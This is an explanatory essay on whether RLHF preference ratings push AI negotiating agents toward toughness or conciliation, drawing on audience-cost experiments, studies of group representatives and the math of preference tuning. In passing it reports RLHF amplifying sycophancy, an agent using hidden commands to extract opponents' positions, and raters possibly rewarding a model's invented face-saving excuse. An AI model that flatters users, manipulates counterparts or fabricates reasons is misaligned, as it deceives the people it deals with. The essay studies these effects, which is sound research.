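# Whether human preference ratings make AI models tougher or more conciliatory negotiators

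## How ratings could make a model tough

Preference tuning trains an AI language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Some of these raters are paid, and others are ordinary users who click on the answer they like. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Businesses have begun to let AI systems negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, used one to negotiate supplier contracts in 2022 (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025).

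In survey experiments, people often approve less of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Political scientists call this loss of approval an audience cost. If the people who rate AI responses also dislike backing down, tuning a model on their ratings could produce a negotiator that threatens, saves face and refuses to concede. Tuning could instead make the model more conciliatory if raters mostly like courtesy and compromise.

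Suppose a seller lists a used camera at $900 and a buyer offers $700. A model writing for the seller produces two replies. The firm one reads: "The price is $900. If I don't hear from you tonight, it goes to someone else." The conciliatory one reads: "I see why you'd try $700. Would $820 work if you collect it this week?" A rater picks one without knowing how the buyer would respond to either. It is unclear which reply most people would pick, but even a small majority either way could have a large effect on the model.

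### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

Pairwise comparison is easy for raters because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. The winner only has to be better than the alternative, so a rater who picks the firm reply may think it is poor bargaining and the conciliatory one is worse.

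The next step turns many such choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is a logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit a reward model so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. The model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. If 60% of raters pick the firm reply in the camera sale, the fitted gap between the two replies is ln(0.6/0.4),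 or 0.405.

Tuning adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A small β (beta) makes the penalty light. The best possible solution has a closed form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives along with the steps before it:

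probability after tuning ∝ probability before tuning × exp(reward / β)

Assume that the starting model gives the two camera replies equally often and never gives any other. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the firm reply by exp(0.405/β). At β = 1 that factor is 1.5, and the tuned model gives the firm reply 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the firm reply appears about 98% of the time. The same arithmetic for other splits gives:

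| Raters who pick the firm reply | Firm replies at β = 1 | Firm replies at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the example in the 80% row to show how tuning exaggerates majorities. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the right-hand column is at the mild end of practice. It also shows that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum. Raters often disagree. The paper cites a disagreement rate of 37% in one widely used dataset of comparisons, though much of that may be noise.

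The result also depends on how often the starting model gives the firm reply. If it did so 1% of the time, a 60% majority for the firm reply at β = 0.1 would raise that to about 37%. If it never gave the firm reply, no majority could make the trained model give it.

All these figures describe an idealised optimum, so 98% is not a forecast for any real model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula and lists what the formula leaves out. Developers fit reward models to a finite number of comparisons, the networks cannot represent every pattern of preference, and limited computing power constrains the tuning. Tuning can also exploit errors in the reward model.

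The direction of the shift has better support than its size. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. When the researchers had a model draft several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

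Their theorem covers any detectable trait of a reply, including toughness. Tuning makes a trait more common exactly when the average value of exp(reward/β), under the starting model, is higher for replies with the trait than for replies without it. Only comparisons between a reply that has the trait and one that lacks it can create this difference. However many times raters compare two courteous compromises, we can't tell from those ratings whether they would prefer a firm reply to either.

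A majority preference for firm replies doesn't determine whether training makes a model firmer, either. Before tuning, a model might give one conciliatory reply half the time and ten equally common firm replies the other half. Raters prefer nine of the firm replies to the conciliatory one 60% of the time. The tenth insults the buyer, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. Firm replies win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average reward is lower than the conciliatory reply's, because the insult's reward is 4.6 below it and the other nine are each only 0.405 above it. Very light tuning would therefore make the model slightly softer. Tuning at β = 0.1 would make it firm 98% of the time and nearly eliminate the insult, so the same training can make a model firmer on price and more polite.

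### The parts of toughness

People call a negotiator tough for at least five reasons, which don't always occur together. The reasons also differ in what a rater has to see to judge whether they apply.

| Part | In the camera sale | What the rater must see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price held | The seller gives ground late and in small steps | Several rounds of offers |
| Threat made | "It goes to someone else" | The reply |
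| Refusal to concede | The seller would rather lose the sale than go below $900 | The reply, and the end of the talks to know what it cost |
| Tone | Curt or hostile wording | The reply |
| Consistency with earlier words | Having called $900 final, the seller does not take $820 | The earlier messages |

Vaccaro and colleagues supply the best evidence here that a negotiator's manner and the price it gets can vary separately. They had 253 people write instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. They used a language model to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance as independent dimensions. Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often but claimed less value in those deals, while agents with dominant instructions claimed more.

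Two agents both claimed a lot of value, but their opponents rated them very differently. The one that claimed the most used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their positions, and their ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. The other, which was instructed to prepare at length before bargaining, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' ratings. Both were tough negotiators if judged by price alone, but a rater who saw only the transcripts might well have preferred the agent that prepared.

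Researchers can score a negotiation by its outcome alone, ignoring the negotiator's manner. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) proposes a score for buyers that combines the surplus they gain, how far they move the price, and how closely the goods match what they wanted. A rater judging a single reply has none of this information, and Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the last message of a conversation. The rater can see a threat or a rude phrase and check the reply against earlier messages, but has to guess how it will affect the price.

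### From voters to raters

Research on voters gives one reason to expect ratings to make models tough. In survey experiments, voters learn that a leader threatened another country and then backed down, and they say whether they approve. Raters who read part of a transcript and say which reply is better are also judging a negotiator largely by words, without taking part in the negotiation.

The comparison between ratings and audience costs is loose. An audience cost is the difference in approval between a leader who threatened and backed down and one who never threatened. Raters compare two replies to the same message, so the seller has already made a threat in both cases or in neither. If the seller has made one, raters can punish a retreat, but they can't choose a reply in which the seller never threatened. That option was available only at an earlier message, where a rater would have judged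 the threat without knowing whether the seller would carry it out.

A voter also has a stake in the dispute, since a leader's humiliation is in some sense the country's, whereas a rater usually has no stake in the camera sale. A rater who played the buyer would have a reason to like concessions, and one who had sent the agent to sell the camera would have a reason to like firmness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that tuning produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Lambert lists this arrangement among the unsettled questions of data collection. If the conjecture holds for bargaining, raters with a stake would reward whichever conduct served their interests, and experiments using raters without one would miss the effect.

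Ratings can pass the voters' dislike of retreat on to a tuned model only if four conditions hold. Raters must share that dislike, and their other preferences, such as a liking for politeness, must not outweigh it. The conversations they rate must include bargaining, or a trait learned from other conversations must carry over to bargaining. Finally, later training must not remove the effect.

Raters are a different group from voters. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, under detailed instructions from the developer. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, leaves open whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values. Some raters are AI models, but developers do not disclose what share. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour the opinions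 of some social groups over those of others, and that the rankings of groups are broadly similar across reward models. This result, which concerns social, economic and political opinions, is a reason to doubt that raters' tastes match the public's in general, but it is little evidence of whether raters are more or less hawkish than voters.

Lambert stresses that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number. Raters can therefore like firmness and still make the model softer. Suppose their liking for firmness adds 0.4 to the reward of the firm camera reply and their dislike of its curtness subtracts 0.6. The net gap is −0.2, so about 45% of raters pick the firm reply, and tuning at β = 0.1 cuts its frequency from 50% to 12%.

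There is direct evidence that raters' taste for agreeableness carries over into models tuned on their preferences. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had been tuned on preferences collected two years earlier from a larger group that included these participants. Participants preferred these two, which were also more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human preferences and found that raters rewarded politeness in most of them, but apparently not in general data from Arena, a public site where users vote between models.

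Sycophancy can also make a model tougher, because it means agreeing with the user, who may want a fight. If a seller writes that the buyer's offer is an insult and asks for help with a reply, the agreeable response is to draft a harsh one.

Raters may seldom see a negotiation. The conversations behind PRISM-X, for instance, covered topics of the participant's choice, personal values and controversial subjects. Any firmness that raters reward in, say, arguments about politics would then have to carry over to haggling over a price. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts, examples and training to strengthen each of 24 traits in turn in three language models, then measured how much the other traits changed. Those traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the one being strengthened.

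The direction of the changes was hard to guess. Training on examples of cooperation raised punitiveness in all three models, and also raised compliance with harmful requests. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the changes from a description of the experiment, its forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual changes (at best about 0.35). Hunter and colleagues did not train on raters' choices, and they ran each combination of trait, method and model once, so the figures are a rough guide. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model trained to be agreeable in chat will be agreeable in negotiations.

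Preference tuning is often not the last stage of training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, it is followed by reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with some rewards coming from automatic checks and others from an AI judge. A trait may or may not survive such a stage. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tracked two trained-in preferences, one for cheese and one for America, through further reinforcement learning. After training on harmless prompts, the cheese preference remained at 90% or more in every version, while the preference for America ended between 19% and 89%. Neither preference is similar enough to toughness to show whether toughness would survive.

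Ratings are still in use at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, though the stated aim of post-training is behaviour in line with a written constitution. Developers have good reason to do without raters when a program can check the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends checkable rewards wherever a task allows them because they are cheap, consistent and harder to game than a learned reward model. The final price of a camera is easy to check, so a developer could produce a very tough negotiator by training it on that price alone, without any influence from raters' tastes.

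## How voters judge threats, retreats and compromise

Political scientists took up audience costs to explain how a threat can be believable. A government can threaten war without losing anything, so its opponent has good reason to suspect a bluff. In 1994 James Fearon proposed that voters give leaders something to lose. If voters turn against a leader who threatens and then does nothing, a public threat is risky to make and therefore easier to believe. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, quote Fearon's expectation that voters would mind a loss of "credibility, face, or honor".

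Historical cases are poor evidence of whether voters punish bluffs, because leaders who expect punishment tend not to bluff. The empty threats on record probably come mostly from leaders who expected to get away with them. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides at random who reads about a bluff.

### The original experiment

In a 2004 survey reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) gave 1,127 American adults one of several accounts of a country invading its neighbour. In the "stay out" version, the US president says the United States will stay out of the conflict. In the "empty threat" version, the president says the US military will push the invaders out if the attack continues. After that the two accounts are the same. The attack continues, the president sends no troops, and the invader wins. Respondents then said whether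 they approved of how the president handled the situation.

Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat (95% interval 10 to 22). Tomz also varied how far the president went before retreating, from words alone to a display of force and then a limited use of force. The penalty rose from 16 points for words alone to 32 for the limited use of force. The penalty appeared throughout the population and was clearest among politically active citizens.

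The experiment shows only that respondents preferred a president who never made a threat to one who made a threat and dropped it. People sometimes take this result to mean that the public likes tough leaders, but no version had a president who threatened and then fought, or one whose threat worked, so the experiment could not have detected a liking for threats.

Two people with very different views could both contribute to the 16 points. A pacifist might think the president was wrong to threaten war, while a nationalist might think the president was wrong to abandon the neighbour after promising to help. If they rated AI negotiators, the pacifist's ratings would push a model towards conciliation and the nationalist's towards toughness.

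Tomz asked people for their reasons. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure falls to 61% without those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. But people aren't always good judges of why they dislike something, so a better test is to change the story and see how approval changes.

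### Separating the threat from the retreat

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, added a version in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. With three versions, the audience cost splits into two parts:

(back down − stay out) = (follow through − stay out) + (back down − follow through)

Each term is the average approval in that version. The first bracket on the right is the belligerence cost, the approval a leader loses by threatening at all. The second is the inconsistency cost, the approval a leader loses by not doing what they said they would. The two always add up to the full audience cost.

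On a seven-point approval scale, Kertzer and Brutger's American respondents lowered a leader's rating by 0.56 points for making a threat (belligerence) and 0.80 for backing down from it (inconsistency), or 1.36 in all. About two-fifths of the penalty was therefore for the threat itself. The researchers concluded that the usual two-version experiment may exaggerate how much people care about consistency.

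The name "belligerence cost" is a little misleading. The president who follows through has both made a threat and sent troops, so the measure mixes dislike of threats with dislike of war. Someone who doesn't mind a stern warning but hates the idea of American soldiers dying would be counted as punishing belligerence.

The average also hides a disagreement between doves, who punished the president for belligerence, and hawks, who rewarded it. Brutger and Kertzer (2018) later found in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* that both groups care about the country's reputation but mean different things by it. Hawks worry that the country will look inconsistent, while doves worry just as much that it will look belligerent and too ready to intervene.

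### The same experiment in seven countries

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) ran the three-version experiment in seven democracies in early 2023 for *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*. Each comparison had about 2,000 respondents per country, compared with roughly 450 to 700 in the original. The study's supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, gives the results on the seven-point scale, where negative numbers mean lost approval.

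| Sample | Belligerence (follow through − stay out) | Inconsistency (back down − follow through) | Full audience cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original US study | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
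| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| All seven countries | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

Respondents in all seven countries punished leaders for empty threats, though on average only about half as heavily as in the original study. They also preferred a leader who followed through to one who backed down. Their views on belligerence varied much more. Germans and Israelis preferred a leader who never got involved, Nigerians strongly preferred one who threatened and fought, and Brazilians and Japanese hardly distinguished between the two. The seven-country average for belligerence, +0.19, is well within the range that chance could produce.

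Threatening and fighting lowered Americans' approval in the original study but raised it in 2023. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues speculate that the war in Ukraine made intervention more attractive in a story about one country invading another. If they are right, people's approval of threats depends partly on the news, and the same could be true of raters.

The full audience cost is therefore a poor measure of whether a public likes threats. It is smaller in Nigeria than in Germany, yet Nigerians rewarded leaders for carrying out a threat, while Germans punished them for it.

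Individual hawkishness explains part of the variation. The supplement pools the seven countries and fits a straight line to each part of the cost. With hawkishness h running from 1 (most dovish) to 5 (most hawkish), the lines are:

belligerence = −0.80 + 0.34h

inconsistency = −0.15 − 0.24h

Putting in three values of h gives:

| Hawkishness | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
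| 1 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| 3 | +0.22 | −0.87 | −0.65 |
| 5 | +0.90 | −1.35 | −0.45 |

Hawks and doves both like the empty threat least, but doves would rather the leader had made no threat, while hawks would rather the leader had sent in the troops. The switch from punishing belligerence to rewarding it comes at a hawkishness of about 2.4, which is below the average in every country except Japan. The straight lines are only approximate at the extremes. Hawkishness also can't be the whole explanation, because Israelis were among the more hawkish respondents and still punished belligerence.

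### Breaking a promise to stay out

If people dislike inconsistency as such, they should also punish a leader who promises peace and then fights. Levy and colleagues tested this in 2014 on 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. In each scenario, a president either threatened to intervene or promised to stay out, then either sent troops or didn't. The table gives the share of respondents who approved.

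| | President sends no troops | President sends troops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatened to intervene | 29% | 53% |

The president scored 22 points lower after backing out of a threat than after staying out as promised. Entering a war after promising to stay out scored 12 points lower than fighting after a threat.

This design isolates consistency better than the three-version one. When Kertzer and Brutger compare following through with backing down, the two presidents differ both in whether they kept their word and in whether they fought. Here each action appears once with a matching statement and once with a conflicting one. On average across the conditions, 52% approved of a president whose words and actions matched and 35% of one whose didn't, a gap of 17 points. Threatening instead of promising peace lowered approval by only 5 points on average,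 and using force raised it by 7.

These respondents also showed almost no belligerence cost. About as many approved of the president who threatened and fought (53%) as of the one who stayed out (51%), so nearly all of the 22-point penalty came from backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, had already measured approval for every way a crisis can end, including war, and found that the penalty for backing down can be large compared with the approval a leader loses by fighting.

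The sample was not much like the American electorate. It was 58% male, and 86% of participants were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. People who do paid tasks online may well resemble hired raters more closely than voters do, which would make the result more useful here, but the experiment was not designed to study raters.

Levy and colleagues also told some respondents that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed. With this excuse, approval of backing out rose from 29% to 65%, the highest figure in the experiment. That was 14 points higher than approval of staying out from the start and 12 points higher than approval of carrying out the threat. The equivalent excuse for breaking a promise of peace raised approval from 41% to 51%, about the same as approval of carrying out a threat.

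An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found weaker evidence of the same pattern. In that experiment, 39% approved of a justified retreat and 33% approved of never getting involved, a difference that could be due to chance. Levy and colleagues also ran a follow-up that tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, the intelligence by slightly more.

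Most people in these studies accept a leader who changes course for a good reason but object when no reason is given, perhaps because they assume there wasn't one. Respondents who read about the unexplained retreat were 8 points less likely to think the president had learned something new than those who read about the unexplained intervention. That difference may account for some of the gap between the two penalties.

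### Inconsistency or incompetence?

A president who makes a threat and then backs down looks incompetent, even to voters who don't care whether presidents keep their word. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that the standard explanations confuse disapproval of incompetence with disapproval of breaking one's word. Nomikos (2019) presents the argument for a general audience in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*.

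Nomikos defines competence as the ability to get the outcome that the public wants or expects. The standard stories leave out most of what a reader would need to judge this, such as whether the president stayed out because the war was unwinnable, or backed down after learning something about the enemy. Readers have to guess, and they may guess differently for the president who stays out and the one who backs down, even though neither sends troops. If they do, Tomz's comparison changes both the president's consistency and the reader's view of the president's judgement.

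In their own experiment, Nomikos and Sambanis attributed a 28% drop in approval to perceived incompetence, far more than to inconsistency. They also told some respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out. This reduced the measured audience cost, which is the gap in approval between staying out and backing down, even though the president's consistency had not changed.

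Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reach a similar view from history. Leaders often make threats because a hawkish public has demanded a hard line. If the public is angry when such a leader backs down, it may be mainly because it lost the policy it wanted. Snyder and Borghard think the bluff itself does the leader little political harm.

Levy and colleagues' results support part of this and count against the rest. Backing out of a threat raised the share of people who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, and an excuse that made the retreat look wise removed the penalty entirely. Both results fit the incompetence account. The reaction to a broken promise of peace is harder to explain that way, because breaking the promise raised perceived incompetence by only 8 points and hardly affected how people saw the country's reputation, yet approval still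 fell by 12 points. But it did damage trust, raising the share of respondents who thought other countries would doubt future American promises by more than 30 points, about as much as an abandoned threat did. People seem to object to broken commitments as well as to bad judgement, though less strongly.

In another test, Nomikos and Sambanis gave some American respondents the usual story with a foreign leader in place of the US president. If people punish empty threats to protect their own country's honour, the penalty should have vanished. It only shrank, mainly because respondents thought less of a foreign leader who stayed out. Nomikos concludes that people have a general aversion to politicians who behave inconsistently. People can feel that aversion without a stake in the dispute, so a rater who doesn't care who gets the camera might still dislike a seller who calls $900 final and then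 drops the price.

Citing other researchers, Nomikos adds that liberals mind inconsistency less than conservatives do and that women tend to prefer more peaceful options in a crisis than men do. The mix of raters a developer hires could therefore affect whether their ratings make a model tougher or more conciliatory.

### Compromise

All these stories end with either war or nothing, while most negotiations allow outcomes in between. Accepting 60% of what one demanded is a much milder retreat than watching an ally lose a war, though it could still look like backing down.

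Voters' reactions to a compromise seem to depend on who proposes it. Ryan Brutger's *The Power of Compromise* (2021) reports that leaders who propose a compromise themselves can avoid the penalty that audience cost theory predicts. A plausible explanation is that a leader who offers to split the difference appears to be in charge of the negotiation, whereas one who accepts the same split from an opponent may appear to have given in. If so, people punish some concessions for how they came about rather than for how much was given up.

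An adversary's tone also affects which outcomes voters approve of. *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion*, by McManus, describes a study in which Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager asked American adults about different endings to a territorial dispute. When the adversary had used more aggressive language, more people approved of a successful war and fewer approved of a peaceful deal that gave the United States less than half of the territory, even though the language did not change how much land the deal delivered. Respondents apparently considered an even split fair and were less willing to accept a smaller share from an adversary who had been rude.

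In the camera sale, the midpoint between $700 and $900 is $800, so a seller who accepts $820 gets slightly more than an even split. If raters use the same benchmark, they should object less to a concession to $820 than to a concession to $760. They should also object more to the $760 concession if the buyer has just called the camera junk.

People also expect others to punish leaders who back down. In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, presented 1,404 Americans with a scenario about a fictional Country A. The country either made no threat or threatened to attack unless the United States closed a military base. In both cases it then did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval among Country A's people to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat than with no threat. The gap was similar whether Country A was a democracy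 (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0).

This experiment measured what people believe about others' reactions, which could differ from their own. The expected penalty is larger than the 16 and 22 points that Tomz and Levy and colleagues found when they asked people for their own opinions, but the stories differ too much to say that people overestimate it. The belief could itself affect ratings, because developers often ask raters to judge how well an answer serves the user. A rater who doesn't personally mind a retreat might still mark it down, assuming it would embarrass the seller.

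### What a rater would do

None of these experiments involved rating AI outputs, and judging how a president handles an invasion is very different from judging how someone haggles over a used camera. Still, the findings suggest different predictions for different points in a negotiation.

At the first message, the seller can write "If I don't hear from you tonight, it goes to someone else" or leave the threat out. The belligerence cost is the relevant measure for this choice, and by that measure, whether raters would favor the threat depends on who they are. The measure can be compared with a rater's choice by assuming that approval scores in each country follow a bell curve with the spread reported in the supplement. Then, about 56% of the time, a randomly chosen American who read about the threat and the war would give a higher score than one who read about staying out. The figure is about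 41% in Israel and 69% in Nigeria. The comparison also overstates how much hawks approve of making a threat, because they knew that the leader had carried this one out.

Now suppose the seller made the threat, heard nothing that night, and receives an offer of $820 the next day. One reply refuses and the other accepts. Both replies follow the same threat, so the inconsistency cost is the closer match. By the same calculation, following through comes out ahead about 62% of the time across the seven countries, from 53% in Israel to 74% in Nigeria. If raters split 62 to 38 for refusing, the idealised tuning formula with a light penalty (β = 0.1) implies that a model that began by giving the two replies equally often would refuse more than 99% of the time. With a 53% majority, it would still refuse about 77% of the time. Real raters see both replies side by side, so they could easily split differently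 from people who each read one story. In the experiments, following through also meant fighting an invader, which some respondents wanted for its own sake.

The prediction changes if the accepting reply contains a reason, such as "The other buyer has dropped out, so $820 works for me." In Levy and colleagues' experiment, a justified retreat beat a carried-out threat by 65% to 53%. A rater who reacts the same way would choose the concession. The rater usually can't check whether another buyer ever existed, so they might reward a made-up, face-saving reason as readily as a true one.

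The main explanations for the voters' behaviour would therefore show up differently in ratings:

| What raters dislike | First message: threat or no threat? | After the threat: refuse or accept $820? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threat itself | No threat | Little preference, since the threat has already happened |
| Abandoning the threat | No preference | Refuse |
| Bad judgement | Whichever seems likelier to get a good price | Accept if $820 seems a good price |
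| A concession that looks forced | No preference | Refuse, unless the seller proposed $820 or gives a good reason |

Dislike of abandoned threats has the broadest evidence, since a preference for following through over backing down appeared in all seven countries and among both hawks and doves. It is also the easiest to undo, because one sentence of explanation reversed it. Dislike of threats themselves is strong in some people and absent or reversed in others. The evidence on forced concessions is thinner, but researchers could test the effect cheaply by showing raters the same $820 deal twice, once with the seller suggesting the price and once with the buyer doing so.

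Raters who dislike inconsistency would not always favour the tough reply. If the seller had offered $820 on Monday, honouring that offer on Tuesday would be more consistent than demanding $900. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that raters would punish the switch to $900, though perhaps only about half as much as they would punish dropping a threat. Their ratings would then make a model stick to whatever it said first. Whether that made it tough or conciliatory would depend on its opening message, where voters' tastes vary the most.

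## How human negotiators respond to hawkish constituents

A leader who expects voters to punish a retreat has a reason not to retreat, and the same is true of anyone who negotiates for other people. A union official bargaining over pay, for example, needs a deal that the members will accept. Psychologists call the official a representative and the members constituents. They have studied this relationship in bargaining experiments since the 1960s, according to *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of the field.

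A group's preferences shape the behavior of both a representative and a model tuned on human ratings. The representative hears or imagines what the constituents want and decides how much weight to give each of them, whereas the training procedure determines how much weight each rater gets in shaping the model.

Representatives usually bargain more competitively than people who negotiate for themselves, especially if they have to justify the deal afterwards. According to a Dutch-language review, *Oorsprong en gevolgen van parochiale en universele coöperatie in intergroepsconflicten* (Aaldering, van Kleef and de Dreu, 2016), representatives assume their constituents want toughness unless the constituents clearly say otherwise. In collectivist cultures, where cooperation is more often the norm, having to answer to constituents instead makes representatives more cooperative.

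### One hawk among three doves

*When Constituencies Speak in Multiple Tongues* (Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments, with 61, 132 and 87 participants, on how representatives negotiate when their constituents disagree about strategy. Each participant sold a holiday on behalf of a group and read messages that seemed to come from its members but were written by the researchers. Hawkish messages urged the seller to compete, and dovish ones to cooperate. Some sellers had constituents who all agreed, while others had constituents who were split evenly or three to one in either direction. The researchers then measured how much the sellers conceded on price.

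Sellers with one hawk and three doves conceded clearly less than sellers with four doves, but sellers with one dove and three hawks conceded no more than sellers with four hawks. When the factions were the same size, the hawks had more influence.

In the second experiment, the hawkish minority influenced the sellers whether the group was to decide unanimously or by majority vote. Worry about a veto therefore does not seem to fully explain the minority's influence, since a lone hawk can block a deal only when every member has to approve it.

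The 2007 paper says that sellers in the first experiment followed the majority, but that hawkish minorities could weaken the majority's influence. The published version, *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (2009), makes the stronger claim that sellers became more conciliatory only when all the constituents were doves. In both accounts, a hawk's message counted for more than a dove's.

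The researchers think hawks get extra weight because they seem to be protecting the group. A dove asks the representative to cooperate, which the other side might exploit, while a hawk seems too loyal to take that risk. Representatives who generally care about others' outcomes gave hawks as much extra weight as those who mainly care about their own.

The hawk's status in the group did matter. In *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, Aaldering and De Dreu (2012) gave each representative a constituency with a hawkish or dovish majority and one dissenter. They made the dissenter appear high or low in status by inventing members' scores on a trait supposedly linked to success. Each representative then negotiated over several issues with another representative in the same position. A dovish majority led to better joint results only if the lone hawk had low status. With a high-status hawk, the results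 were as poor as with a hawkish majority.

*Negotiating as a Group Representative* adds that hawks have less influence when researchers first prompt representatives to think about both sides' interests. This is a little surprising, because representatives who already had that outlook were no less swayed by hawks. Aaldering and colleagues note that clear instructions generally affect behaviour more than personality does, which may explain the difference.

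### What the toughness earned

Listening to hawks can be a good strategy when the only issue is price, because every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Most negotiations involve several issues, and the sides usually care about them to different degrees, so each can give way on what matters less to it and gain on what matters more. For example, one of the camera seller's replies offered a price of $820 if the buyer collects the camera this week.

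*How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (Aaldering and Ten Velden, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants represented a union or its management in talks about a new labour contract. Two of the five issues mattered more to the union and two mattered more to management. The constituents on both sides were either all hawks or all doves. Representatives of hawks opened with higher demands but finished with less, both individually and jointly. Representatives of doves shared more information, made fewer threats and reached an impasse less often. They also proposed more and better trades, so their success did not come from simply giving in.

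*Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022) reports four later experiments that tested whether doves still do well against hawks. The first two used similar contract talks over a chat program. Representatives could win a €30 bonus if their constituents approved of the deal. The best possible trades gave each side 810 points, while meeting in the middle on every issue gave each 645.

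In the first experiment, with 93 pairs, both representatives in each pair again had the same kind of constituents. Thirteen pairs representing hawks and four representing doves failed to reach a deal. The researchers gave each person in those pairs 495 points, half the lowest joint total of any successful pair. With those scores included, representatives of doves averaged 673 points and representatives of hawks averaged 634.

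Impasses explain nearly all of this gap. If the two groups contained about the same number of pairs, the published averages imply that representatives who reached a deal earned roughly 690 points in both groups. Hawkish constituents seem to have made their representatives less likely to reach a deal, without making the completed deals much worse. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, dovish pairs also reached better agreements.

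The second experiment paired 110 representatives of hawks with 110 representatives of doves, without telling them that their constituents differed. The hawkish side earned 764 points on average and the dovish side 576. This gap was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but met it when the researchers left out impasses (p = 0.022). The researchers also ran a version in which the two sides' interests were directly opposed on every issue, and the averages were 651 for the hawkish side and 507 for the dovish side.

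The results of the two experiments for talks with room for trades fit into one table of average points:

| Representative's own constituents | Against doves | Against hawks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doves | 673 | 576 |
| Hawks | 764 | 634 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither competed. The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the table combines different groups of participants and its results depend on counting an impasse as 495 points.

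The same reasoning could apply to AI negotiators. A company might gain by using a tough model while its trading partners use softer ones. If raters' preferences made every popular model tough, most negotiations would resemble the bottom-right cell, where both sides do worse than two doves would.

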